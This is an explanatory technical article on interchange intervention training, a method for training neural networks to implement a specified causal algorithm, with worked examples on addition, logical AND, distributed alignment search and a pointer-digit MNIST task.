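# Interchange intervention training: making neural networks implement a known algorithm

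## Causal models, neural networks and interchange interventions

Interchange intervention training (IIT) is a method for training a neural network so that its internal computation follows an algorithm specified in advance. Ordinary training scores only the network's answers. IIT also scores how those answers change when the network's internal state is altered in a controlled way, which pushes chosen parts of the network to behave like the algorithm's intermediate steps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* and tried it on vision, navigation and language tasks. The method and most of its vocabulary come from a test that some of the same researchers had devised for already trained networks.

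A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, which each compute a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, usually followed by a simple step such as turning negative results into zero. A neuron's value on a particular input is its activation. The last layer produces the output, for example a score for each possible answer. To train the network, we run it on examples with known answers and compute a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers. Gradient descent then uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in that direction. After many repetitions, the network's answers are usually right.

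This procedure does not fix the intermediate steps. Every weight and activation can be inspected, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a complete account at that level does not let people understand the principles behind the network's behaviour. The researchers want to know when a simple algorithm faithfully describes what the network does.

### Algorithms as causal models

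A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of its parents, the variables it directly depends on. Variables without parents are inputs, variables that no other variable depends on are outputs, and the rest are intermediate variables. For example, the algorithm that adds three digits by computing (a + b) + c has three inputs, one intermediate variable S = a + b, and the output S + c. On the input (1, 3, 5), S is 4 and the output is 9.

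A causal model maps inputs to outputs, and it can also be used to evaluate counterfactual claims about a system and predict the effects of interventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry explains. An intervention replaces the rule for a variable with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged. Suppose the input stays (1, 3, 5) but we set S to 9. S no longer depends on a and b, but the output rule still adds c, so the result is 14. This is a counterfactual output, which is what the algorithm would give if S were 9.

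An interchange intervention takes its constant from a second run of the same model. The input under study is the base input, and the one that supplies the constant is the source input. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. Running the algorithm on the source gives S = 9. Running it on the base while holding S at 9 gives 9 + 5 = 14, which is the sum of the source's first two numbers and the base's third.

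A neural network is also a causal model, with its neurons as the variables and its weighted sums as the rules. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists neural networks with Turing machines and Python programs as computational models, most of which already have an intuitive causal reading. The same operation therefore works on a network. Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, and a researcher suspects that a group of its neurons holds a + b. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the group's activations. Then she runs it on (1, 3, 5), overwrites the group's activations with the recorded ones, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the group plays the role of S, the network must output 14.

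We can set S to 9 directly in the algorithm, but we don't know beforehand which pattern of activations represents 9 in the network, or whether any pattern does. Copying the pattern that arises on (4, 5, 6) avoids this problem, because if the hypothesis is right, that pattern must represent 9.

### Alignment, causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

The researcher expresses where they suspect S sits as an alignment, which assigns each variable in the algorithm to its own set of neurons. The sets do not overlap, and some neurons may belong to none of them. Under that alignment, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the algorithm and the network always give matching outputs. For digits from 0 to 9, the addition task has 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs of base and source to check for S.

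Agreement on all million pairs would support two conclusions that Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) draw in their own version of the addition example, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The aligned neurons encode a + b, and the rest of the network combines them with c just as the algorithm does. The activations of those neurons may still vary with c, since nearly everything in a densely connected network depends on nearly everything else, but the agreement shows that this variation doesn't affect the answer. A densely connected network can therefore have an abstraction with only a few connections.

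An alignment also fails if two inputs leave the aligned neurons in exactly the same state but give S different values in the algorithm, because one neural state would then have to stand for two numbers. If an algorithm has several intermediate variables, a full check has to change them together as well as singly. Geiger and colleagues show this in their 2023 paper with a network whose weights they set by hand. The network decides whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. There are three possible shapes in each of four positions, which makes 81 inputs. The network passes all 81² = 6,561 cases in which one of the two intermediate variables is swapped, and all 81³ = 531,441 cases in which both are swapped, each from its own source input.

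Trained networks rarely pass every case, so researchers report the share that match. This is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which Geiger and colleagues defined in the 2022 paper as an average over all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in X}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{C},b,s,V)=\kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N},b,s,\Pi(V))\big)\Big]$$

X is the set of inputs, b is the base and s is the source. IntInv(𝒞, b, s, V) is the output of the causal model 𝒞 on b when its variable V is set to the value it takes on s. The other term is the output of the network 𝒩 on b when Π(V), the neurons aligned with V, are set to the values they take on s. The function κ turns the network's raw output into an answer, typically by picking the option with the highest score, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the base and the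 source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. Images and sentences give far too many pairs to test them all, so in practice the average is taken over a random sample.

Suppose a network answers correctly and V has two equally common values. IIA will then be at least 50% even if the chosen neurons have no influence on the output, because the result counts as a match whenever the base and the source share the same value of V. IIA is also an average, so it does not show which pairs of inputs produce the mismatches. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes IIA as a graded measure of how faithful an interpretation is, but Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, are dissatisfied with a single global number and use the pairwise results to divide the inputs into a region where the interpretation holds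 and one where it does not.

### Why correct answers do not reveal the algorithm

There is more than one way to add three numbers. One could add b and c first, or a and c, or add all three in a single step and pass the total on. These algorithms agree on every input, so no test of answers, however large, can tell them apart. They do come apart when the intermediate variable of each takes its value from (4, 5, 6) while the base is (1, 3, 5):

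| Algorithm | Ordinary output on the base | Value copied from the source | Output after the interchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b) + c | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| a + (b + c) | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| (a + c) + b | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| a + b + c in one step | 9 | 15 | 15 |

Some pairs of inputs can't distinguish between the algorithms. With the numbers from the 2021 paper's example, (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, all three two-step algorithms give 12, because each source number exceeds its counterpart by the same amount. The definition covers all pairs because one successful swap is weak evidence.

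In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) investigated which of these algorithms a real network had learned. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then measured IIA for each candidate at each layer. They aligned the intermediate variable with directions in the layer's activations, found by optimisation, rather than with fixed neurons. Up to layer 4 they could locate each of the three numbers separately, so no adding had taken place. By layer 11 only the total was left. Between these layers, none of the two-step algorithms fitted fully. The one that starts by adding the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has not yet reached the third number when it processes the second.

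The one-step algorithm scored perfectly at every layer, but its variable holds the whole sum and so doesn't specify the order of addition. A high IIA is only as informative as the hypothesis it supports. Pîslar and colleagues call the one-step model trivial. They also note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, because one can always add useless steps. IIA can rank only the algorithms that somebody has thought of.

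### Why reading a variable off the activations is not enough

An easier way to look for S would be to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the value of S from the activations of some neurons. If the probe predicts a + b accurately, those activations contain the information, but the network's answer may not depend on it.

Geiger and colleagues illustrated the point in 2021 with a network of three hidden neurons, which compute a + b, a + b + c, and c. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network outputs the middle neuron's value. The sum is always correct, and a probe on the first neuron recovers a + b perfectly. Copying that neuron's value from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5) changes it from 4 to 9, but the output stays at 9, where the algorithm (a + b) + c gives 14. Over all one million pairs of digit inputs, the IIA of this alignment is 6.7%, which is the share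 of pairs in which both inputs have the same a + b.

Changing the output weights to 1, 0 and 1 does not change the network's answer on any of the 1,000 inputs or the result of any probe of the hidden neurons. But the output is now computed as (a + b) + c, so the swap yields 14 and the IIA is 100%. A single interchange intervention therefore distinguishes two networks whose answers and probe results are identical.

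Such unused information is common enough to matter in larger networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it may be left over from earlier processing. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes earlier work on a further risk, that an elaborate probe may infer features the network does not use.

### From testing a network to training one

Interchange interventions first appeared in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), which examined BERT, a language model from Google, on sentence pairs that differ in one word. For example, "the children are not holding plants" entails "the children are not holding flowers", and removing "not" from both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. An algorithm can solve this task by finding the relation between the two differing words, then reversing it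 if the sentence contains "not". The word relation is the algorithm's only intermediate variable. The researchers could decode this relation with probes at 34 of the 36 places they considered in BERT, so probing barely narrowed the search for where BERT might store it.

They then picked one promising place and ran about 7 million interchange interventions there, one for every pair among their 2,678 examples. Every swap within four subsets, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, matched the algorithm. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. BERT therefore followed the algorithm, at least on a small part of the data. It was unclear how much further the match extended, because the search for subsets was not exhaustive and BERT might store the word relation in different places for different inputs. The researchers called the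 method "not yet formally grounded".

The 2021 paper grounded the swaps in the existing mathematical theory of causal abstraction. It also used a harder entailment task, with quantifiers such as "every" and "some", on which a fine-tuned BERT reached 88.5% accuracy. Again, probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at almost every location tested, while interventions succeeded at only a few, and the algorithm again matched BERT only on subsets of the examples. The search was laborious even though Geiger and colleagues had restricted the candidate locations in advance. They tested 14 intermediate variables at each of 11 layers, which required 154 experiments averaging 1.15 hours each.

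A failed swap may mean that the network does not compute the variable, or only that the researcher looked in the wrong place, and the number of possible alignments is "astronomically" large, according to the Stanford AI Lab post. A researcher who cannot change the network's weights has to search for the right alignment, but one who can change them can choose the location first and train the network until its outputs after swaps there match the algorithm's. IIT does this by using the algorithm's counterfactual output as the correct answer for the altered run. With (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the network has to learn to output 14, and gradient descent adjusts the weights as it would for any other example. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss over all such pairs falls to zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

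## The training objective, worked through on a two-input network

Interchange intervention accuracy is a count of matches, and most small changes to the weights leave a count where it was, so gradient descent cannot improve it directly. The IIT loss that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022 runs over the same pairs of base and source inputs, but it measures how far each of the network's outputs is from the right one:

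$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}}(\theta)=\sum_{b,\,s\,\in X}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{C},b,s,V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}^{\theta},b,s,\Pi(V))\Big)$$

Here 𝒞 is the target causal model, the algorithm the network has to learn to implement, and θ is the network's weights. The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for IIA. Loss can be any measure of the gap between the right answer and the network's output. All the experiments in the 2022 paper use cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the right answer a high probability. The function κ does not appear because the loss is computed from the network's raw scores.

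### One update, step by step

1. Draw a base input and a source input from the training data, and pick an intermediate variable V.
2. Carry out the interchange intervention on V in the target causal model. The output is the counterfactual label.
3. Carry out the matching intervention on the network, copying the activations of the neurons aligned with V from the source run into the base run.
4. Compute the loss between the network's output and the counterfactual label.
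5. Backpropagate, which means working from the output back towards the inputs to find how the loss depends on each weight, and take a gradient descent step.

The causal model supplies the labels, so nobody has to annotate the new examples, and N inputs yield N² labelled pairs for each variable. If the model has several intermediate variables, each gets its own loss. (A variant called typed IIT also copies values between different variables of the same kind.)

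The fifth step differs from ordinary training because the output now depends on two runs of the network. The Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes the combined structure as a "Frankenstein" back-propagation graph. Above the copied neurons there is only the base run to go through. At the layer where the copying happens, the path splits. The aligned neurons hold values from the source run, so their share of the gradient flows down through that run. The other neurons in the layer still hold their values from the base run, and their share flows down through the base run. Both runs use the same weights, so a weight below the copied site can receive two contributions, which add up:

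$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Loss}}{\partial\theta_{\text{below}}}=\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Loss}}{\partial h_{\text{copied}}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{\text{copied}}(s)}{\partial\theta_{\text{below}}}+\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Loss}}{\partial h_{\text{kept}}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{\text{kept}}(b)}{\partial\theta_{\text{below}}}$$

The first term trains the lower layers to encode V in the aligned neurons in a form that still works when the rest of the network is processing a different input. The second trains them to supply whatever else the answer needs through the remaining neurons. If the programmer treated the copied activations as constants, the first term would vanish and only the base run would train the lower layers.

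### Adding the ordinary task loss

The sum over all pairs already contains the ordinary task, since copying from an input into itself changes nothing. But such pairs are rare. In the task of adding three digits, they make up 1,000 of the million ordered pairs. IIT therefore normally comes with the usual loss on unaltered runs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}}(\theta)$$

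In their language inference experiments, Geiger and colleagues gave both terms a weight of 1. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues did the same in *INTERPBENCH* (2024), where they trained a collection of small networks to implement known algorithms. They describe the task loss as a safeguard against overfitting to the interventions. Their published training loop draws one variable at random for each pair and takes a separate gradient step for each loss instead of one step on the sum.

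### A network that computes AND correctly in the wrong way

The 2022 paper illustrates an update with a network small enough to check by hand. The task is logical conjunction, where the output is true only if both inputs, p and q, are true. The target causal model has two intermediate variables, V₁ = p and V₂ = q, and its output is V₁ ∧ V₂. Since the intermediate variables just copy the inputs, the algorithm only requires the network to keep p and q separate until the final step.

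The network takes 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons, H₁ aligned with V₁ and H₂ aligned with V₂, and no step that turns negative values into zero:

$$H_1=0.45\,p+0.05\,q,\qquad H_2=0.05\,p+0.5\,q,\qquad O=H_1+H_2-1$$

It answers true if O is greater than 0. On all four inputs it is right:

| Input (p, q) | H₁ | H₂ | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T, T) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
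| (T, F) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| (F, T) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| (F, F) | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | false |

There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source for each of the two variables, so there are 32 interventions. Copying one variable from the source leaves the other at its base value. O depends only on which input supplies H₁ and which supplies H₂, so the 32 interventions produce 16 combinations, each twice. The table below gives O for every combination before and after one IIT update.

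| | H₂ from (T, T) | H₂ from (F, T) | H₂ from (T, F) | H₂ from (F, F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H₁ from (T, T)** | 0.05 → 0.23 | 0 → 0.18 | −0.45 → −0.33 | −0.50 → −0.38 |
| **H₁ from (T, F)** | 0 → 0.18 | −0.05 → 0.13 | −0.50 → −0.38 | −0.55 → −0.44 |
| **H₁ from (F, T)** | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.45 → −0.33 | −0.90 → −0.85 | −0.95 → −0.90 |
| **H₁ from (F, F)** | −0.45 → −0.33 | −0.50 → −0.38 | −0.95 → −0.90 | −1.00 → −0.95 |

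The algorithm outputs true whenever H₁ comes from an input with p true and H₂ from one with q true, which covers the four cells at the top left. With the original weights, only one of these cells is above zero. Each of the other three appears in two interventions, so 6 of the 32 outputs are wrong and IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. Four of the six wrong outputs are exactly 0, so the count depends on treating 0 as false.

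The clearest failure combines H₁ = 0.45 from (T, F) with H₂ = 0.5 from (F, T). In the algorithm, these values stand for "p is true" and "q is true", so the answer should be true. The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and answers false. Each value arises on some input, but no single input produces both, so testing the network's answers on ordinary inputs could not have found the error.

The failure also shows that the network gets (T, T) right only because of a leak between p and q that the algorithm does not have. Each hidden neuron receives 0.05 from the input it should ignore, and without these two contributions the sum would be 0.95, below the threshold of 1.

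### One step of training repairs it

With (F, T) as the base, (T, F) as the source, and H₁ copied from source to base, the causal model's counterfactual label is true, while the network's output is −0.05. Geiger and colleagues give the weights after one update on this combination. The update can be reconstructed from those numbers as a single gradient step with the logistic loss (the two-answer form of cross-entropy) and a learning rate of 0.1, which reproduces all seven published parameters to four decimal places.

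For a label of true, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−O)). Its derivative with respect to O is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Loss}}{\partial O}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{O}}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.05}}\approx-0.5125$$

Gradient descent moves each parameter against the gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each one grows by 0.05125 times the rate at which O increases with it:

| Parameter | Rate at which O increases | Before | After |
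|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from p to H₁ | 1 (p = 1 in the source) | 0.45 | 0.5012 |
| Weight from q to H₁ | 0 (q = 0 in the source) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight from p to H₂ | 0 (p = 0 in the base) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight from q to H₂ | 1 (q = 1 in the base) | 0.5 | 0.5512 |
| Output weight of H₁ | 0.45 | 1 | 1.0231 |
| Output weight of H₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0256 |
| Bias | 1 | −1 | −0.9488 |

On the same pair, the network now computes 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488 ≈ 0.13 and outputs true. The other cells of the large table are also correct. The lowest of the four outputs that should be positive is 0.13, and the highest of the twelve that should be negative is −0.28. IIA is 100%, and the answers on the four ordinary inputs are unchanged. The two leaking weights are still 0.05, but they no longer change any answer.

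The hidden layer here is too small to show one weight receiving gradients from both runs. H₁ and H₂ have separate weights, so the source run trains H₁'s weights and the base run trains H₂'s. Adding a layer below it that multiplies both inputs by a shared weight g, initially 1, leaves the hidden values unchanged, but g affects H₁ through the source run and H₂ through the base run. With the original weights, the gradient of g is −0.5125 × 0.45 − 0.5125 × 0.5, or about −0.23 from the source run and −0.26 from the base run.

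The logistic loss on the pair used for training fell from 0.718 to 0.631, but the repair came with a slight rise in the average loss over all 32 interventions, from 0.497 to 0.502. The update raised every output in the table, including the twelve that should be negative. Those twelve moved closer to the threshold without crossing it, which did not affect IIA because IIA depends only on which side of the threshold each output falls.

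### Zero loss implies causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the target causal model is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. They assume that the loss function is never negative and is zero only if the network's answer is right (Loss(x, y) = 0 implies x = κ(y)).

The proof takes three steps. A sum of non-negative terms can be zero only if every term is zero. So for every base b and source s,

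$$\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{C},b,s,V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}^{\theta},b,s,\Pi(V))\Big)=0$$

By the second assumption, it follows that

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{C},b,s,V)=\kappa\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}^{\theta},b,s,\Pi(V))\Big)$$

This equation, for all b and s, is the definition of causal abstraction for the variable V.

The converse is false. All of the repaired AND network's interventions match, but its loss is well above zero because the loss also penalises right answers given with low confidence. Geiger and colleagues count this as an advantage, since they do not expect the loss to reach zero in practice.

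With cross-entropy, the loss never reaches zero, because that would require a probability of exactly 1 for the right answer. But the proof also works under a weaker condition, that the total loss is below ln 2, or about 0.693. Each pair's loss is then also below ln 2, so the right answer has a probability above one half in every intervention. That makes it the network's most probable answer, and IIA is 100%. Even this condition is much stricter than necessary, since the repaired AND network has an IIA of 100% with a total loss of about 16.

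### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem covers only the pairs in the sum. If the sum runs over a training set, we cannot infer from a loss of zero what the network would do with new inputs, or with activations from training inputs copied into runs on new inputs. In practice, researchers also estimate the loss from sampled pairs.

Even a sum over every possible input covers only the activations that some input produces. In the original AND network, H₁ takes the values 0, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. The alignment does not assign a truth value to H₁ = 0.3, so the network's behaviour in that state can neither confirm nor contradict the algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which some activations are the same for every input. Copying these activations between runs changes nothing, so they can never cause a mismatch, but setting them to a new value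 by hand may well change the network's behaviour.

The result is also limited to one alignment and one algorithm, both of which the researcher has to provide. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) gives this as the main difference between IIT and its own approach, in which a network has to learn from experience what happens when parts of it change. In addition, plain IIT never copies neurons outside the alignment, so they can carry part of the computation unnoticed. Gupta and colleagues added a loss to prevent this.

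The aligned neurons don't have to contain the computed value of the variable, either. Suppose the neurons aligned with S = a + b store a and b separately and a later layer adds them. Copying them from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5) brings over the 4 and the 5, and the network outputs 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as the algorithm requires. IIA is 100%, even though the network adds a and b later than the alignment implies. The match shows that all the information about S that later layers use passes through those neurons, but not whether S has been computed by then.

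Finally, the loss changes one variable at a time. For each variable V, it compares the network with a version of the causal model in which every other intermediate variable is marginalized out. Marginalizing a variable means removing it and connecting its parents directly to its children. In the AND example, marginalizing V₂ leaves a model that computes V₁ ∧ q. If the loss is zero for both V₁ and V₂, the network matches both reduced models, which is a weaker condition than matching the full model.

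A small change to the AND network makes it pass every intervention on one variable but fail when both are changed together. In the new network, H₁ holds exactly p, H₂ holds exactly q, and two more neurons outside the alignment hold second copies of p and q. Later layers compute H₁ ∧ H₂, but reverse the answer whenever H₁ and H₂ both differ from their second copies. On ordinary inputs, neither differs. An intervention on one variable can make only that one differ, so all 32 interventions succeed. But if the base is (F, F) and both H₁ and H₂ come from (T, T), the algorithm gives true and the network gives false.

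This can't happen in the original AND network, because H₁ and H₂ together determine the output and the 16 combinations in the table cover every joint swap. For larger networks, the general definitions include joint interventions. For example, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines interchange interventions on any number of separate groups of variables, each with its own source input. Adding these to the sum would extend the guarantee to them, but each additional source multiplies the number of cases by |X|.

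### Training the alignment instead of the network

IIT fixes the alignment and changes the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of objective to do the opposite. Its method, distributed alignment search (DAS), freezes the weights of a trained network and searches for where the network represents each variable.

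DAS does not assume that a variable occupies its own set of neurons. The activations of a layer with n neurons are a point in n-dimensional space, and the neurons are just one choice of axes for that space. A variable may lie along a direction that involves many neurons at once. DAS therefore learns a rotation R of the axes. To carry out an intervention, it rotates the activations of the base and source runs, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back, and lets the network continue. The two methods solve mirror-image problems:

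$$\text{IIT:}\ \min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta;\Pi)\ \text{ with the alignment }\Pi\text{ fixed}\qquad\qquad \text{DAS:}\ \min_{R}\ \mathcal{L}(R;\theta)\ \text{ with the weights }\theta\text{ fixed}$$

The 2023 paper has its own AND network to show why the axes matter. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20°, and it answers true if O is greater than 0:

$$H_1=p\cos20^\circ-q\sin20^\circ,\qquad H_2=p\sin20^\circ+q\cos20^\circ,\qquad O=H_1+H_2-1.8$$

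This network also gives the right answer on all four inputs. If we align H₁ with V₁, take (F, T) as the base, and copy H₁ from (T, T), the algorithm gives true, but the network computes 0.598 + 0.940 − 1.8 = −0.26 and answers false. Over all 32 interventions, the IIA of this alignment is 93.75%. Rotating the hidden layer by −20° recovers p on the first axis and q on the second. Copying the first rotated coordinate instead of H₁ gives exactly the network's hidden state on (T, T), so O is 0.08 and the answer is true. With the rotated axes, every intervention produces the hidden state of one of the four inputs, and IIA is 100%.

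Given this network and the alignment with single neurons, IIT would change the weights until those neurons passed the test, even though the network already implemented the algorithm along different axes. Because IIT alters the network to fit the hypothesis, a high IIA afterward describes the altered network. DAS leaves the weights unchanged, so a high IIA after DAS is evidence about the original network.

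That evidence can be much stronger than a search over neurons suggests. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, the task that their hand-set network solves. A brute-force search assigned the two equality relations to groups of neurons and reached an IIA of 60% at best, while DAS found a rotation that reached 100%. They could not recover the identity of the first object from the directions that DAS had found for the left-hand equality relation. IIA for that variable was 51%, about chance. In a language model trained on entailment, DAS also reached 100% for a variable that records whether one word entails another, but the representation could be split into the identities of the two words. The model had stored the information needed to compute the relation but had not yet computed it.

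A search over rotations may find a direction that works by accident if the space is large enough. Geiger and colleagues tested this on frozen networks with random weights, which solve the equality task only half the time. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input.

Both methods need an algorithm that can generate the counterfactual labels. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) tries to relax this requirement for methods like DAS. Like DAS, it fits a rotation in a frozen language model, but it does so without a prepared list of base and source pairs, and it finds that a larger pool of source inputs makes up for the missing list. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) keeps the algorithm but reduces the computation needed for the search by learning only the few directions to be copied instead of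 a full rotation. It uses this version of DAS to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

*pyvene*, a Python library from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), can run both DAS and IIT with almost the same code. The user names the layer and component to intervene on, and the library saves the activations from the source run and writes them into the base run. In their example of a DAS update, the base is "The capital of Spain is", the source is "The capital of Italy is", and the label is "Rome". The update changes only the rotation. For IIT, the user chooses an intervention that copies activations directly, turns on gradients for the model's own weights, and runs the same kind of counterfactual pass.

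## Reading the digit that another digit points to

The first experiment in the 2022 paper applies IIT to images. Each image shows four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid, and the top-left digit points to the one the network has to report. If the top-left digit is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4, 5 or 6, the bottom-left; and if it is 7, 8 or 9, the bottom-right.

*Pointer Value Retrieval* (Zhang, Raghu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task to test whether networks can learn a two-stage rule, in which one part of the input determines what to do with another, or mostly match new inputs to similar training examples. The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Each digit is 28 by 28 pixels and sits at a random spot in a 40 by 40 block, so the whole grid is 80 by 80.

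### The causal model and its alignment

The target causal model has the four digit images as inputs and four intermediate variables, Y_TL, Y_TR, Y_BL and Y_BR, for the digits in the four corners. The output rule is

$$O=\begin{cases}Y_{\mathrm{TR}} & \text{if } Y_{\mathrm{TL}}\in\{0,1,2,3\}\\ Y_{\mathrm{BL}} & \text{if } Y_{\mathrm{TL}}\in\{4,5,6\}\\ Y_{\mathrm{BR}} & \text{if } Y_{\mathrm{TL}}\in\{7,8,9\}\end{cases}$$

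The model looks up each image's digit from the label that MNIST supplies, so it doesn't describe how to recognise a handwritten 7. It specifies only that the network should identify the four digits separately and then use one of them to choose among the other three.

Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, using the same settings as Zhang and colleagues. Most of its layers are convolutions, which move a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. The weights are the same at every position, and each sum depends only on a small patch of the image. After the first convolution, a max-pooling step keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. After both steps, an image of 80 by 80 pixels becomes 64 grids of 20 by 20 values, one for each filter in the first convolution.

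The alignment divides each of these grids into quadrants. Q_TL consists of the top-left quadrants of all 64 grids and is aligned with Y_TL. The other three corners are aligned in the same way. Each corner has 64 × 10 × 10 = 6,400 values.

Take a base image with 1 and 8 in the top row and 3 and 5 in the bottom row. The pointer is 1, so the answer is 8. The source image has 6 and 4 above 2 and 3, and its answer is 2. Copying one variable at a time from source to base gives these counterfactual labels:

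| Variable copied | Top row afterwards | Bottom row afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y_TL = 6 | 6, 8 | 3, 5 | 3 |
| Y_TR = 4 | 1, 4 | 3, 5 | 4 |
| Y_BL = 2 | 1, 8 | 2, 5 | 8 |
| Y_BR = 3 | 1, 8 | 3, 3 | 8 |

In the first row, the label differs from both the base's answer and the source's, so the network has to apply the pointer from the source run to the digits of the base run to produce it. In the last two rows, the answer stays the same, which trains the network to ignore digits that the pointer does not select.

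### Combinations that never occur in training

Zhang and colleagues made the task hard by keeping certain digits out of certain corners of the training images. The top-right digit is never 1, 2 or 3, the bottom-left digit is never 4, 5 or 6, and the bottom-right digit is never 7, 8, 9 or 0. In the test images, each of these corners contains only the digits excluded from it in training. The pointer can be any digit in both sets. Counting only which digit is where, there are 10 × 7 × 7 × 6 = 2,940 possible training grids and 10 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 360 possible test grids.

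The training set still contains everything needed to learn the rule. Each digit appears as a pointer and in two of the other three corners. A person who worked out the rule from the training images could easily apply it to the test images, so the split tests whether a network has learned the general rule.

The two convolutional networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, ResNet18 and VGG, had not. Both reached 100% on the training images. Without the split they also reached 100% on new images, but with it their test accuracy fell below the 10% that guessing would give. When the pointer is 0, the answer in training is never 1, 2 or 3, because the top-right corner never contains those digits. The networks learned this pattern and gave 1, 2 and 3 very low scores whenever the pointer was 0. In the test images, a pointer of 0 always means that the answer is 1, 2 or 3, so a network that always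 follows the pattern gets every test image wrong.

This is a failure to learn the intended rule, but the training data fit "report the selected digit" and "report the selected digit, but never a 1, 2 or 3 from the top right" equally well, and more images of the same kind would not help. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this sort in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They also give an example with three coloured MNIST digits, where the hue of the ink correlates with the size of the digit. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. When a single digit was edited, though, their answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which hue-based labels differed from shape-based ones.

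The problem affects other architectures besides convolutional networks. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when one feature of the input never varies during training. They showed for linear models that the error on new data depends on the feature's influence, which is roughly how often changing the feature changes the right answer. Their experiments with Transformers and other networks were consistent with this result.

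### Typed IIT

Plain IIT, which copies each variable only into itself, cannot fix this. Copying the top-right quadrant of one training image into the top right of another puts a different permitted digit there. The counterfactual labels therefore follow the same pattern as the ordinary ones, so a network could match them all and still never output 1, 2 or 3 when the pointer is 0.

Typed IIT removes this restriction. The four digit variables have the same possible values, and the four quadrants have the same shape, so Geiger and colleagues treat them as variables of one type and copy between them. Write T-IntInv(ℳ, b, s, V, V′) for the output of a model ℳ on the base b when V′ is set to the value that V takes on the source s. The typed loss is

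$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{typed}}(\theta)=\sum_{w,\,w'}\ \sum_{b,\,s}\mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathrm{T\text{-}IntInv}(\mathcal{C},b,s,Y_w,Y_{w'}),\ \mathrm{T\text{-}IntInv}(\mathcal{N}^{\theta},b,s,Q_w,Q_{w'})\Big)$$

where w and w′ each range over the four corners and CE is the cross-entropy. There are 16 combinations of corners, and the four with w = w′ are the plain interventions.

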